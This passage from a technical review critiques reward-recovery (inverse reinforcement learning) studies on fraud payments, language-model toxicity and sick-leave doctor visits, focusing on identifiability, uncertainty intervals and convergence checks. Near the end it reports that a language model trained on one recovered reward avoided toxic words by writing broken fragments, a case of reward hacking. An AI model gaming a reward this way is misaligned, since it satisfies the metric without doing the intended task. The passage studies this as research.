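He and colleagues model a fraudster who picks each payment from 64 candidates. The method adapts 48 from real payment histories and draws the other 16 more freely. The reward is linear in features such as switching cards after a rejection. The researchers judge the result mainly by whether synthetic payments from the learned policy help train fraud detectors. In a 30-day test on two live detectors, the share of all fraud found among the riskiest 2 per cent of payments rose by 3.19 and 2.84 percentage points.

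This is good evidence that the synthetic payments are useful but weak evidence about the reward weights, since quite different weights might generate equally useful payments. A recovery test would simulate fraudsters with known weights, using the same candidate lists and the same model of the payment system's responses. Repeating the test with 128 candidates would show whether the estimated weights depend on the length of the list.

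The training objective also provides a check on convergence. It includes a penalty of (c/2)‖θ‖² on the weights, where c sets its strength. At a solution, each weight that has not reached its upper or lower limit must therefore equal

(expert's average feature − policy's average feature) / c

If the weights fail this check by more than sampling noise, the alternating updates have not settled.

The language-model studies contain a kind of recovery test, because the researchers knew the reward they had trained the models on. Joselowitz and colleagues trained two small models to write less toxic text, using a classifier's score as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' output. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy.

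Those scores do not determine the size of the reward. For the smaller model, eight of the 60 rewards from successive passes classified toxicity similarly well but differed considerably in magnitude. The researchers see this variation as a strength because it offers several plausible interpretations of the model's preferences. But the eight rewards come from one optimisation run on the same data, so their range is not a confidence interval.

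The smaller model gave toxic output in 12.38 per cent of cases before training on either reward, 6.71 per cent after training on the original reward, and 6.15 per cent after retraining on a recovered reward. The recovered reward therefore reproduces the behaviour closely, but this result does not determine the reward's scale.

Bou and colleagues compare a text from the trained model with one from the original. As with other preference data, the likelihood can be computed without sampling to estimate Z. They split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The log determinant of the posterior covariance fell from −196 with a single round to −897 with five, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 76 and 75 per cent. They interpret the fall as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity.

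If the reward has one weight for each of the model's 2,048 hidden features, the typical standard deviation per weight fell only from about 0.95 to 0.80. It is also unclear whether the single round used all the pairs. If it did, exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior in one round or several, and the difference would be approximation error. If it used a fifth of them, the other posterior may be narrower only because it used more data.

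Bou and colleagues' approximation also treats the weights as independent, which can make intervals much too narrow. If two weights have a true posterior correlation of 0.99, the best independent approximation makes each standard deviation about seven times too small. They report good calibration for predicted preferences between texts, but this does not rule out overly narrow intervals on the weights. Simulating preference pairs from known weights would test the intervals directly.

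Training a model on the posterior mean reward exposed a difference between rounds that accuracy on pairs can miss. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward.

**Medical care.** Van der Laan and colleagues estimated how employed men who fall ill would behave if they couldn't see a doctor for the first three days. At γ = 0.90, the expected discounted number of visits falls by 0.225 (interval 0.198 to 0.251). At γ = 0.99 it falls by 0.232, so this result hardly depends on the discount factor.

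The normalised rewards are much more sensitive to the assumed discount factor, γ. The reward for working without seeing a doctor is set to zero. The estimated reward for staying at home without seeing one on the first day of illness is then 0.18 at γ = 0.90, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.43, and 0.86 at γ = 0.99, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. The difference between the two estimates is more than twice the margin of error of the first interval, and neither interval accounts for uncertainty about γ.
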